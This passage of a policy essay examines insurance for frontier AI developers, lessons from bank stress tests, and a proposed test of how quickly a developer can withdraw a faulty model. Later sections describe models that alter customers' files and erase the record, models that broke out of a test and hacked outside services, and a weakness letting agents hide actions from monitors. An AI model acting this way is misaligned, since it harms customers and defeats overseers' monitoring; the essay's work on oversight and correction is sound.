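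When Trout wrote, a $20 billion liability would probably have bankrupted the smaller frontier developers, though he thought Anthropic might be able to raise more money. Since its share sale, Anthropic could probably pay such a claim itself, and another $2 billion of insurance would add little for victims. Trout's proposal survives this change because his main argument is about other causes of carelessness, such as the race for customers and founders' overconfidence, but the case for insuring the richest developers now rests almost entirely on inspection.

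### Shared residual liability

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the other frontier developers would cover the remaining damages. Each would owe a share based on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power and AI revenue. He took the idea from American state associations in which insurers pay the claims of a member that fails. The proposal also resembles the second layer of the Price–Anderson scheme, but without a fixed limit per company.

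The main purpose is to make developers watch each other. Suppose six copies of the $100 million firm are all under this rule, and one of them runs the 1% risk. That firm still stands to lose only its own $100 million, so its expected loss is still $1 million and it still has no reason of its own to spend $5 million on the precaution. But its five rivals could now lose $100 million each, which adds a combined expected loss of $5 million. They would gain by paying $4 million towards the precaution, or by refusing to cooperate with the firm until the firm took it.

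Sharing the cost of a disaster leads AI developers to police one another only if they know about a rival's risks and can press it to reduce them. Developers keep their models' internal workings secret from one another. Friedman suggests that they negotiate common safety practices and outside audits, with an exemption from competition law. The cost of a disaster would also fall on only a handful of frontier developers, some of which might fail in turn, whereas reactor owners can divide the cost of an accident among 95 reactors.

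A developer might also take more risks if it expected its rivals to pay for the harm it caused. The simplest answer is to charge the rivals only after the developer has exhausted its own money. Friedman isn't sure this is best, because a bankrupt developer's staff and models might end up with a less careful company or a foreign competitor. He therefore also considers charging the rivals earlier and treating their payments as loans that the developer must repay.

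### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond is an investment, unlike the bond that an oil company posts. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the company that wants protection pays them a high rate of interest, called the coupon. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money pays for the damage, and the investors lose that part. Otherwise they get their money back. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

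AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for frontier developers. Developers that scored well on an independent safety index would pay a lower coupon. The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a coupon of 10% to 14% because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. The article treats this as a minimum and suggests the market could grow to several billion dollars.

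At the initial size, the effect on developers' conduct would be small. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if it improved its score enough to cut its coupon by 4 percentage points. That is about 0.1% of the $3.65 billion that the best-selling model in the earlier example earns.

The cover would be secure because the money is already there when the disaster happens. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that this also makes it expensive. Some economists hope that trading in the bonds would reveal how dangerous investors think AI is. The paper gives two reasons to doubt this. Developers know far more about their models than investors do, and someone would still have to set standards and carry out audits before anyone could price the bonds.

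There is also no agreed trigger for payment. A court judgment would be accurate, but victims would wait years for the money. A measurable event, such as a model acquiring computing power without permission, would allow quick payment but might not match the harm done. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), no market in these bonds has formed because there is no accepted trigger.

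### Harm too large for any bond

| Cover or harm | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| First AI catastrophe bonds, AI Frontiers' estimate | 0.35–0.5 |
| Trout's minimum cover for each developer | 2 |
| Price–Anderson limit for one reactor accident | 16.3 |
| Most commercial cover any company can buy, Trout's estimate | 20 |
| Damage to the public from Fukushima | over 90 |
| Hurricane Katrina | 125 |
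| Covid-19, cost to the United States | 16,000 |

Friedman uses Katrina and Covid-19 to indicate how much harm AI could do by disabling infrastructure or helping somebody release a virus. Assurance need not cover the whole loss to change behavior. In Shavell's problem, covering half of the $1,000 million loss is enough to make the precaution break even. But a developer could cover only a tiny fraction of the loss from a pandemic. A measure that cut the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $16 billion to the public, but a developer with $100 billion at stake in assets and insurance would pay at most $100 million for it.

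If a disaster left no courts and no one to make a claim, no payment could follow. Trout accepts that nobody can sell insurance against human extinction, but argues that precautions against large, survivable disasters should also reduce the risk of unsurvivable ones where the two have common causes. This seems reasonable for disasters caused by a stolen model or a dangerous biological capability, but less so for those caused by a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction.

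The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would increase punitive damages when a smaller accident could have been a catastrophe. If an accident did $50 million of damage but had a 1% chance of doing $50 billion, a court could add $500 million. The developer would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe, after which there might be nobody left to collect the money. But the court would have to estimate the probability, and each percentage point in its estimate would change the award by $500 million.

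### Harm that nobody can trace to one model

Suppose criminals use models from three companies to write software that disables a hospital network, and afterwards nobody can tell which model wrote the part that did the damage. A victim who can't show that a particular developer caused the harm will probably lose in court, and the developer's insurer will then not have to pay. Shared residual liability doesn't help, because it begins only after a court has found one developer liable. Friedman acknowledges that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable.

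An oil well or a reactor has a location and an owner, and Price–Anderson makes the reactor's owner responsible for all compensation, whichever supplier was at fault. Trout favors similarly concentrating liability for AI harm on one party, regardless of fault. That would simplify claims, but it could lead the other parties to do less about safety, as could a safety minimum that binds only one company.

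A catastrophe bond could instead pay out once AI-related losses across the whole industry passed a set amount. AI Frontiers concedes that this would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, because all of them would share the cost of one company's carelessness. In 1980, California's Supreme Court chose a comparable solution for people harmed before birth by the drug DES, who could not tell which manufacturer had supplied their mothers. It let them recover damages from manufacturers according to market share. The rule was fairly just because each manufacturer had sold essentially the same drug. But AI models differ in how readily they help criminals, and dividing losses by market share would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size.

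### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Supporters of compulsory insurance answer most of these objections by arguing that whoever carries the risk has a reason to inspect the developer and charge it less if it is careful. The scheme could therefore prevent harm even if the cover was far too small to pay for that harm.

Nuclear power is the best example for those who argue that insurers make an industry safer. American Nuclear Insurers, the only company that sells the first layer of cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each premium to an engineering rating. The premium can't give owners much incentive to improve safety, because the average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025 and halving that would save less than $1 million. The inspections may well matter more. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the same plants, so it is hard to know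 how much of their safety is due to the insurer.

Trout cites research in which monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses, because a competing insurer that makes a customer safer can lose that customer to a rival with a cheaper policy. Mutuals also do well at prevention, perhaps because their owners know the business and pay for each other's accidents. These findings support his proposal for a single mutual to insure frontier AI developers. But under ordinary negligence rules, courts often judge a firm by the usual practice of its industry, so an insurer that covered every frontier developer could reduce its payouts by keeping that practice undemanding. Trout therefore wants strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it followed usual practice.

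Insurers have a worse record with risks that nobody had thought about. According to Trout's review, they priced nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths fairly well, but did not anticipate the attacks of September 11, 2001, or businesses' claims for lost income during Covid-19. After such surprises they raised prices sharply or stopped selling cover. Trout points out that governments and financial markets did not foresee these events either, but that is a reason to doubt that an insurer's discount would reflect a real reduction in danger from a new model.

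Careful and careless oil companies posted the same $25,000 bond, so the bond did not reward good maintenance. If the coupon on an AI bond instead depended on a safety index built from the developer's own reports, the developer would have the same incentive to understate its risk as the German banks that estimated their own default rates.

Insurance for AI probably depends most on how well insurers can inspect developers. An insurer can verify that a developer has a security team and has kept an earlier model ready to run, but it is much harder to verify how honestly staff report faults or whether a model behaves the same way outside a test. An insurer would need at least as much access as METR had inside Anthropic. If the insurer lacked that access, the developer would, like Shavell's utility, have a large policy and less reason to take care.

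### Insurance that pays for the repair

Nearly all of these schemes pay out only after harm, and a badly chosen trigger could discourage a developer from correcting a model before harm occurs. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* considers a model rollback as a possible trigger for a catastrophe bond but notes that rollbacks may not match insured losses. A more serious problem is that investors would lose money whenever the developer rolled back a model, so they would charge more to a developer that did so readily.

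An insurer that has to pay victims has the opposite interest. Withdrawing the model that altered customers' files cost its developer $60 million in sales. An insurer facing a possible $2 billion claim would gain by covering that loss if withdrawal reduced the chance of the claim by more than 3 percentage points.

Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for requiring companies to insure against their own losses. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission worried that an owner might be unable to afford to clean up its own plant. It now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to stabilize and decontaminate the reactor, separate from the money for compensating the public. An equivalent policy for AI developers could replace part of the revenue they lose while a faulty model is off the market.

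An insured developer should still bear some of the loss, since full cover would give it less reason to test a model before release. If it bore the first $20 million of a $60 million loss, for instance, the insurer would pay the other $40 million. The insurer would also have to agree within a day or two that the fault was real, so its engineers would need access to the model before anything went wrong.

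## What bank stress tests have shown and missed

Bank supervisors, like insurers, need to know a firm before it gets into trouble, and stress tests are one way to do that. The tests helped end a banking panic in 2009, but supervisors have also passed firms that collapsed a few months later.

### The parts of a test

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Columbia law professor Kathryn Judge describes how the work of a stress test is usually divided. The regulator writes the scenario, the bank supplies data about its business, and the regulator's model calculates how the bank would fare. The regulator also has to decide on the pass mark, the consequences for a bank that does badly, and how much to publish. The examples below come from the Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test*.

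| Part | What it settles | The American test in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | What goes wrong | Unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall 30% and share prices fall 58% |
| Data | What the bank owns and earns | Detailed figures from 32 banks |
| Model | How the scenario turns into losses and revenue | The Federal Reserve's own models, almost unchanged from 2025 |
| Pass mark | How little capital is too little | Common equity of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets |
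| Consequence | What a bad result costs the bank | Nothing in 2026; normally a larger buffer |
| Publication | What outsiders can check | The scenario, an outline of the method and each bank's result |

The example bank from the beginning has 400 million dollars in mortgages, 400 million in company loans and 600 million in risk-weighted assets. If the regulator's model predicts losses of 2.5% on the mortgages and 8% on the company loans, the bank loses 10 million plus 32 million. If it earns 18 million over the same period, its capital falls by 24 million, which gives the 4.3% buffer calculated earlier.

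Now suppose the model's projected loss rate on company loans is 6% instead of 8%. The bank's capital falls by only 16 million and its buffer drops to about 3%. The bank needs 8 million less capital for the same loans, so banks care a great deal about the details of the model.

The Federal Reserve tries to make its scenario harsher when the economy is strong. Unemployment in the scenario must peak at 10% or more (Barr 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). It therefore has to rise at least 5.5 points if actual unemployment is 4.5%, but only 2 points if it is already 8%. Borrowers look safest in a boom, and a scenario that always added the same number of points would then understate how many could default.

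### The 2009 test

By the autumn of 2008, investors could not tell how much large American banks would lose on mortgages, and the banks could not give them a credible answer. Investors assumed the worst and sold the banks' shares, which made it harder for the banks to raise new capital. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve designed a stress test for the 19 most important institutions. The scenario was a longer and deeper recession than forecasters expected, with a further steep fall in house prices. Supervisors also reviewed the data and assumptions behind the banks' own estimates.

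US regulators published the stress test results for each bank in May 2009. Ten of the 19 banks needed more capital, $75 billion in all, and had six months to raise it. Nine raised it from private investors, and the tenth, the car lender GMAC, took government money.

Supervisors could safely publish such a large shortfall because Congress had already authorized 700 billion dollars for a rescue program in October 2008. Without public money, a supervisor who finds that a bank is 10 billion dollars short must either publish the figure and risk a run on the bank, or hide it and make the test worthless. With public money available, the supervisor can publish the figure and tell the bank to raise the 10 billion or accept it from the government.

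*Stress Testing During Times of War* (Judge, 2020) argues that tests during a crisis are viable only if regulators have the means to deal with whatever bad news the tests uncover. Regulators without those means will reasonably hesitate to look for it. Judge's *Stress Testing During a Pandemic* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) adds that such support may need a time limit. Barr agrees that the public backstop played a big role in 2009, and thinks that putting public money at risk also made it more important for the test to be rigorous. AI developers have no comparable backstop.

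### What share prices can prove

Bank shares recovered after the 2009 stress test results, and the price of insuring large banks' debt against default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis. Barr, who helped run the test, takes this as evidence that it worked. But the government was also guaranteeing bank debt, the Federal Reserve was lending enormous sums, and the recession ended that summer. Share prices would probably have risen somewhat without the test.

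Economists try to remove such influences by comparing each bank's share price movement with the market's on the day of the news. If bank shares rise by 3% on average and one bank's shares rise by 8%, the other 5 points probably reflect something investors learned about that bank. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, applied this method to the 2009 test. They found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and that shares fell at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner later found unusually large price movements and heavy trading around the release of results in other years too, especially for riskier banks.

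These studies are good evidence that the tests gave investors new information, but they cannot prove that the information was correct, since investors would have reacted the same way to a mistaken result they believed. A lack of market reaction is also ambiguous, because investors may have expected the result or ignored it. The only real check on a stress test is a crisis, and several firms have had one soon after passing.

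### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, used a stress test to set their capital requirement. In July 2008 the regulator's director still described both companies as adequately capitalized. The government took control of them in September, and the Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion.

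In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen re-examined the regulator's model for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, a key component of the test. They found that the regulator never changed the model or its parameters while the rule was in force. Mortgage lending changed greatly in those years, as lenders accepted smaller down payments and asked for less proof of income, so the relationship between borrowers' characteristics and default in older data no longer reliably predicted defaults.

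Frame and colleagues also found that the scenario's fall in house prices was too mild. Congress had told the regulator to base its scenario on the worst mortgage defaults that a sizeable region of the country had already suffered. The regulator chose loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma, whose economies slumped after oil prices fell. Between 2006 and 2012, house prices fell by more than a quarter nationally.

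These two errors multiply. Suppose the model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and that each default will cost 20% of the loan, for a total loss of 0.4%. If careless lending raises defaults to 6%, and lower house prices raise the cost of each to 40%, the loss is 2.4%, six times as much. The companies' legal minimum capital for the mortgages they guaranteed was 0.45%, which would cover the first loss but less than a fifth of the second.

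### Europe before 2014

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and found that seven were short of capital, by a total of 3.5 billion euros. The average shortfall was about 38 million euros per bank tested, compared with almost 4 billion dollars in the American test. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but in November Ireland had to accept an 85 billion euro rescue, largely because of its banks' losses.

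The next round, in July 2011, covered 90 banks and found a capital shortfall of 2.5 billion euros. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank that lent to local governments, passed with a capital ratio of 10.4%, against a minimum of 5%. In October it could no longer borrow, and the French and Belgian governments broke it up.

Neither scenario included a default by a European government, although investors feared one and Greece defaulted on much of its debt in 2012. Judge's argument is one possible explanation for the leniency. There was no common European fund for failing banks, so a country that exposed a large shortfall would have had to pay for it from its own budget, and Ireland's budget could not cover it. National supervisors also supplied much of the information about their own banks, which is a second reason to expect optimistic results. It is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

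Before running its 2014 stress test, the European Central Bank checked whether banks had valued their loans correctly. Earlier rounds had done much less of this checking, and even a severe scenario is a poor test of a bank that has overstated the value of its loans. The 2014 exercise found 25 of 130 banks short of capital, by a total of 25 billion euros.

### Silicon Valley Bank

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had about $210 billion in assets and had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. It crossed the $100 billion threshold for testing in 2021, but rules from 2019 had reduced the tests to one every two years for banks of its size and gave newly covered banks time to prepare. Its first test was due in 2024.

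An earlier test would probably not have caught the problem. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into government-backed bonds that paid low fixed rates, and these lost value when interest rates rose steeply in 2022. The Federal Reserve's test scenarios were recessions with low or falling rates, in which such bonds gain value.

The example bank has 200 million dollars in government bonds. If they are long-dated bonds that lose about 6% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise, a rise of two points costs 24 million. This is as much as the bank lost in the recession. If rates fall by two points instead, the bank gains 24 million. The same bonds can therefore wipe out the bank's recession losses on paper or double them, depending on which way the regulator assumes that rates will move. (How much of this shows up in a bank's official capital depends on its size and how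 it classifies the bonds. Silicon Valley Bank could leave nearly all of its losses out.)

The test also measures capital rather than cash. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew 42 billion dollars in one day and had asked for about 100 billion more by the next morning. The calculation omits contagion, the spread of one bank's trouble to others. Signature Bank closed two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, and First Republic failed within two months. Governor Barr (2025) names contagion as a known gap in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* and says that supervisors should make conservative choices elsewhere to allow for it.

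The Federal Reserve has since tried other scenarios, including one that combined recession with inflation and one in which large financial firms outside banking failed, but these scenarios did not affect any bank's capital requirement. Interest rates still fell in the main scenarios for 2025 and 2026.

### The 2026 results

American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake* reports that banks did well in the June 2026 stress test, and the Federal Reserve says all 32 stayed above their minimum common equity requirements. In the test's scenario, they would have lost more than $708 billion in total, including about $200 billion on credit cards and $160 billion on business loans. Their common equity would have fallen from 12.8% of risk-weighted assets to 11.2% before recovering.

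A drop of 1.6 points looks small for such large losses because banks keep earning during the scenario. The Federal Reserve explains that loan losses were larger than in 2025, but higher projected interest income more than made up for them. Part of this income came from interest rates falling less than in the previous scenario. That choice had little to do with how careful the banks were, but it partly explains why the drop was smaller than in other recent years.

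The scenario's severity is also unclear. Commercial property prices fell by 39%, compared with 30% in the previous year's scenario, and share prices by 58%, compared with 50%, but economic output fell by 4.6%, compared with 7.8%. The Federal Reserve calls the two scenarios similar in severity. When the 2026 scenario was still a proposal, Barr judged its severity to be at the low end of past tests. The results are reassuring about a recession of this kind, but much less so about one with rising interest rates or a run by depositors.

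### Whether banks should see the test in advance

Until 2026 the Federal Reserve published each year's scenario and a general description of its models, but withheld many details of the models. In December 2024 banking trade associations sued, arguing that an opaque process should not determine how much capital a bank needs. The Federal Reserve responded in 2025 by proposing to publish its models in full and to invite comments on the models and scenarios every year.

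Supporters of disclosure mostly argue from fairness. In the Federal Reserve's (2025) announcement, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said that firms should face clear rules and that the public should be able to examine how the regulator sets capital requirements. Another governor, Miran (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, called the test obscure and argued that outside scrutiny would improve it over time. This is a serious point, because in the example above one questionable loss rate raised the bank's capital requirement by 8 million dollars, and a bank can't show that a loss rate is wrong if it can't see it.

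Barr compares full disclosure to handing out the exam questions beforehand. His evidence comes from the late 2010s, when some banks bought short-term "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. These were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. Suppose the example bank buys a one-year contract that pays 8 million in the scenario. Its buffer falls as far as if the model had used the lower loss rate. But if a real downturn builds over two years, the contract expires and a new one costs far more, just when the bank needs it. Supervisors eventually dealt with these hedges, but the banks had exploited the test even without seeing the full models.

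He also expects banks to object in their comments when a loss rate is too high but not when it is too low, so each round of corrections could lower the requirements a little. If every bank knows which assets have low projected losses in the models, they may all buy the same ones.

In *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, an earlier version of their study, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) describe the housing regulator's test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as "complex and fully disclosed". Barr uses the case as a warning that a public test becomes formulaic. But the errors the study identifies are an old model and a mild scenario, and a regulator could make both with an undisclosed test. The case supports Barr only if publication makes a model harder to change. It probably does under the new procedure, because the Federal Reserve must invite comments before making any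 material change.

The two sides also disagree about how much capital is at stake. Barr calculated that the proposed models of credit, market and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 and 2025 tests, or roughly $115 billion. In its proposal, the Federal Reserve treated a new model of bank revenue as largely offsetting this increase. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model will draw on banks' own estimates, which gives them a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. The German banks' estimates of their own default rates suggest that his concern is justified.

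The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 over Barr's opposition. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste* reports that they closely follow the 2025 proposals. The public will comment each year on scenarios and material changes to models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year instead of one, and the worse result will count. The Federal Reserve expects the package to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their total. *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reports that the trade associations dropped their lawsuit in December.

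Some of the reduction in swings will come from the two-year averaging that starts in 2028, but averaging also delays capital increases when a bank becomes riskier, a drawback that the fairness argument tends to leave out. If the example bank took on riskier loans and its projected loss rose from 4% of risk-weighted assets to 6%, the average would be 5%, and the bank would have a year before it needed capital for the other percentage point.

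Barr would prefer to stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. Fixed rules would determine how much capital each bank needs, and they would be somewhat stricter than today's for banks with large trading businesses. Supervisors could then keep the models private and change the scenarios whenever they liked, because a bank could no longer complain that a secret calculation had raised its requirement. This would resolve much of the legal dispute but, as he admits, it would match requirements less closely to each bank's risks.

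### When a test changes what a firm does

A test without consequences can leave a firm or agency unchanged. Rory Van Loo, a law professor who studied such exercises inside and outside finance, writes in *Stress Testing Governance* (2022) that they have too often failed to improve preparation much for the crisis that followed. In 2019, the year before Covid-19, American agencies rehearsed their response to a deadly pandemic spreading from China. They also simulated a hurricane striking New Orleans some months before Katrina flooded the city in 2005.

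The pandemic exercise exposed shortages of medical supplies and confusion about which agency was in charge, and both problems remained in 2020. After the hurricane exercise, officials postponed some of the follow-up work for lack of money. In each case the scenario was adequate and officials had learned what was wrong, but no one had set aside funds to fix it or had to do so by a particular date.

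In the 2009 stress test, each bank that needed more capital had six months to raise a specific amount, and the government could become a shareholder if it failed. From 2011 the Federal Reserve could also stop a bank's payouts to shareholders if the bank failed the annual test or if supervisors thought its planning was poor. Large banks complained that because they could not predict the results, they paid out less and held more capital than they would have chosen. This is some of the clearest evidence that the test affected their behavior, and the effect came from the unpredictability that the new rules are meant to reduce.

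Large banks' common equity has risen from roughly 5% of risk-weighted assets in the financial crisis to 12% or more. Barr gives the stress test part of the credit, but the size of its contribution is unknown because Basel III raised minimum requirements over the same years. Banks also got better at measuring their own risks. Supervisors reviewed that ability every year, but the test's effect on it is even harder to determine. In 2020 the Federal Reserve gave up its power to block payouts by banks that planned poorly and moved the review into ordinary supervision. Barr now thinks this may have made the stress test less valuable.

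A penalty also needs to depend on something a firm can't easily stage for the day of the test. Banks could buy a hedge just before the calculation, but they could not quickly fake the sale of $10 billion of new shares or a working system for tracking their losses. Yale economist Metrick (2019) would have supervisors concentrate on risk management outside a crisis and use severe scenarios to learn about new dangers. He would be cautious about forcing sudden changes in one bank's capital and would instead use the results to adjust the countercyclical buffer for all banks.

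Supervisors who follow this advice still need a way to act when a single firm does very badly. Barr would let them keep the power to impose an individual capital requirement in exceptional circumstances, even after separating the test from the normal rules. Without such a power, supervisors might learn from a secret and imaginative test exactly which bank was in danger but be unable to make it hold more capital.

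## Testing whether a developer can correct its models when that is costly

A regulator could not learn enough about an AI developer from a calculation like the one in a bank stress test. A developer can put off much of the cost of correction by leaving a faulty model running, so the regulator would have to test the developer's conduct as well as its finances. In a correction stress test, the regulator would examine whether a developer could and would correct a model under commercial pressure. The regulator would specify a fault in the model and a business setback. The developer would have to show how fast it would stop the model, what its customers would use instead and how it would cover the lost sales. No regulator appears to run such a test yet.

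### How it differs from other AI tests

Most testing of frontier models measures what a model can do, as in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Under the company's rules, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. After experts also watched Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system, OpenAI put it at the Critical level.

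These results help OpenAI decide which safeguards Astra needs, but they don't show how long the company would take to withdraw Astra from its customers, or whether it could afford to. A correction stress test would also be useful for a model with unremarkable scores, since a model can ruin customers' files without being good at hacking.

The Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test to examine how financial firms respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank warned that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually or in groups, and that cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat to financial stability. In a survey by the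 Bank and another regulator, 88% of responding firms expected the hacking abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

This exercise is much gentler than the American capital test. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, systemic firms join voluntarily and in rotation, and the Bank publishes general findings about the sector. In the 2024 round, firms modeled the effects of an imaginary disruption, supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. The Bank planned a separate exercise for December 2026, in which financial authorities would practice coordinating their responses to several AI incidents at once. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank is also considering AI turmoil for its next system-wide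 exercise, which follows a shock through banks, investors and markets together, but had not decided as of October.

The participants in all of these exercises are financial firms and authorities, and the AI developer is at most part of the scenario. But a developer that withdraws a popular model disrupts every bank that relies on it, and banks may be less ready for this than they think. The consultancy KPMG (2026) reports that more than nine in ten banking executives believe they could withstand a large AI disruption, though around half have run only one such scenario test and more than a quarter have run none. If banks practiced doing without a model for some weeks, its developer would have one less reason to leave it running.

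The Bank's 2026 test comes closest to such practice. Its scenario is the failure of a cloud computing provider, and the Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027.

### One test, step by step

Suppose a regulator tests a developer that earns 800 million dollars a week, 40% of it from one model.

| Part | The regulator's choice in this example |
|---|---|
| Fault | On long tasks, the best-selling model sometimes alters customers' files and deletes the record of having done so. Nobody knows why, and the repair will take 13 weeks. |
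| Commercial shock | A rival launched a better model last week and is offering to move the developer's customers for free. |
| What the firm must show | A timed drill, a working fallback model, a repair plan and a cash forecast |
| Pass mark | The model is off the market within 12 hours of the first altered file, and the firm has enough free cash for 13 weeks without its sales. |
| Consequence | The firm has six months to put right whatever it failed, and may not start training a larger model until it has. |

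The long repair is deliberate. The model in the earlier example, which altered customers' files, needed only six days because engineers understood the fault.

The regulator can't expose real customers to a harmful model, so it would have to test detection and withdrawal in separate drills. To test detection, outside evaluators could train a copy of the model to misbehave occasionally and run it on a sealed replica of the developer's service, with invented customers, on a day the monitoring staff don't know in advance. To test withdrawal, the developer could move a small share of its real customers to the fallback model for a few hours.

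OpenAI has already recreated one real incident in this way. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test and put tempting targets around them to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of the simulated tests, while Astra never did. This tested the models' behavior, but a regulator could use a similar setup to find out when a developer's staff notice such an attempt.

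### Time to detect, decide and withdraw

Suppose the fault harms ten customers an hour, and the drill produces these times:

| Step | Starts with | Ends with | Time taken | Customers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The first altered file | An alert reaches the staff | 30 minutes | 5 |
| Decide | The alert | Somebody orders the withdrawal | 30 hours | 300 |
| Withdraw | The order | The last customer loses access | 5 hours | 50 |

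The developer fails the test because it takes 35.5 hours. Better engineering could save at most 55 of the 355 customers, while a decision within four hours would save 260 and cut the total time to 9.5 hours, which is short enough to pass.

OpenAI has set itself much shorter response times for problems in its own research. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags something worrying. The most serious alerts go straight to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a good rule because the teams pause when in doubt instead of prolonging the discussion.

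But OpenAI wrote this rule for training, evaluations and similar internal work, and pausing one experiment costs far less than withdrawing a product. When customers use its models, OpenAI's monitors automatically stop individual tasks that look unauthorized. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a time limit for deciding whether to withdraw a whole model.

Detection may also fail completely. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A test that plants only clumsy faults would miss a problem like this, so in some rounds the evaluators should train the copy to avoid the monitor.

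The regulator should also find out who can order a model's withdrawal. Needing agreement from the chief executive, the lawyers and the head of sales could easily explain a thirty-hour delay. The developer should be able to name one person who can withdraw any model, and a deputy for nights and holidays. The regulator could then telephone that person on a Sunday and time how long the engineers take to act on the instruction. It should also ask whether the person's bonus depends on the model's sales. More people should have to agree to put a model back on sale than to withdraw it.

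### A withdrawal in under five hours

The US government unintentionally tested part of this in June 2026. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, on 9 June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says it received the order on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

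By 9:59 pm, according to *Grounded* in the newsletter AI Central, requests to either model produced an error message directing users to an older one, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had thus decided and acted within 4 hours and 38 minutes. It helped that the company already sent some Fable 5 requests, on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, to Opus 4.8, so the fallback was in daily use and customers knew about it.

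The order cost Anthropic some money. Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* reports that customers who had upgraded since the launch could cancel by 20 June and get a partial refund. The lost sales are harder to estimate, but few customers can have built a business on a three-day-old model, and withdrawing it after a year would have been much harder.

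The government compelled this withdrawal from outside the company, but it used an export law, which controls who may have access to a technology and was not designed for repairing faults. Anthropic didn't accept that there was a serious fault. It understood that the government was worried about a way around the model's safeguards, and said that the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, which other public models could find too. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic can withdraw a new model quickly when the law requires it, but it doesn't show how long the company would take to find a fault in an older model or to decide for itself that the fault was serious enough to act on.

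### Fallbacks and repairs that depend on the faulty model

A fallback model needs enough computing power to serve the customers who move to it, and it must not have the same fault. An older model usually won't have it, but a cheaper model trained on the faulty model's answers may have learned it. The regulator should therefore run the same tests on the fallback.

Customers need more than a replacement model. After a 2022 exercise on corrupted payment data, the Bank of England concluded that firms should plan both to deliver payments another way and to reduce the harm from a disruption, for example by giving customers credit. A developer could help customers identify which of their files the model altered, and refund them without making them ask.

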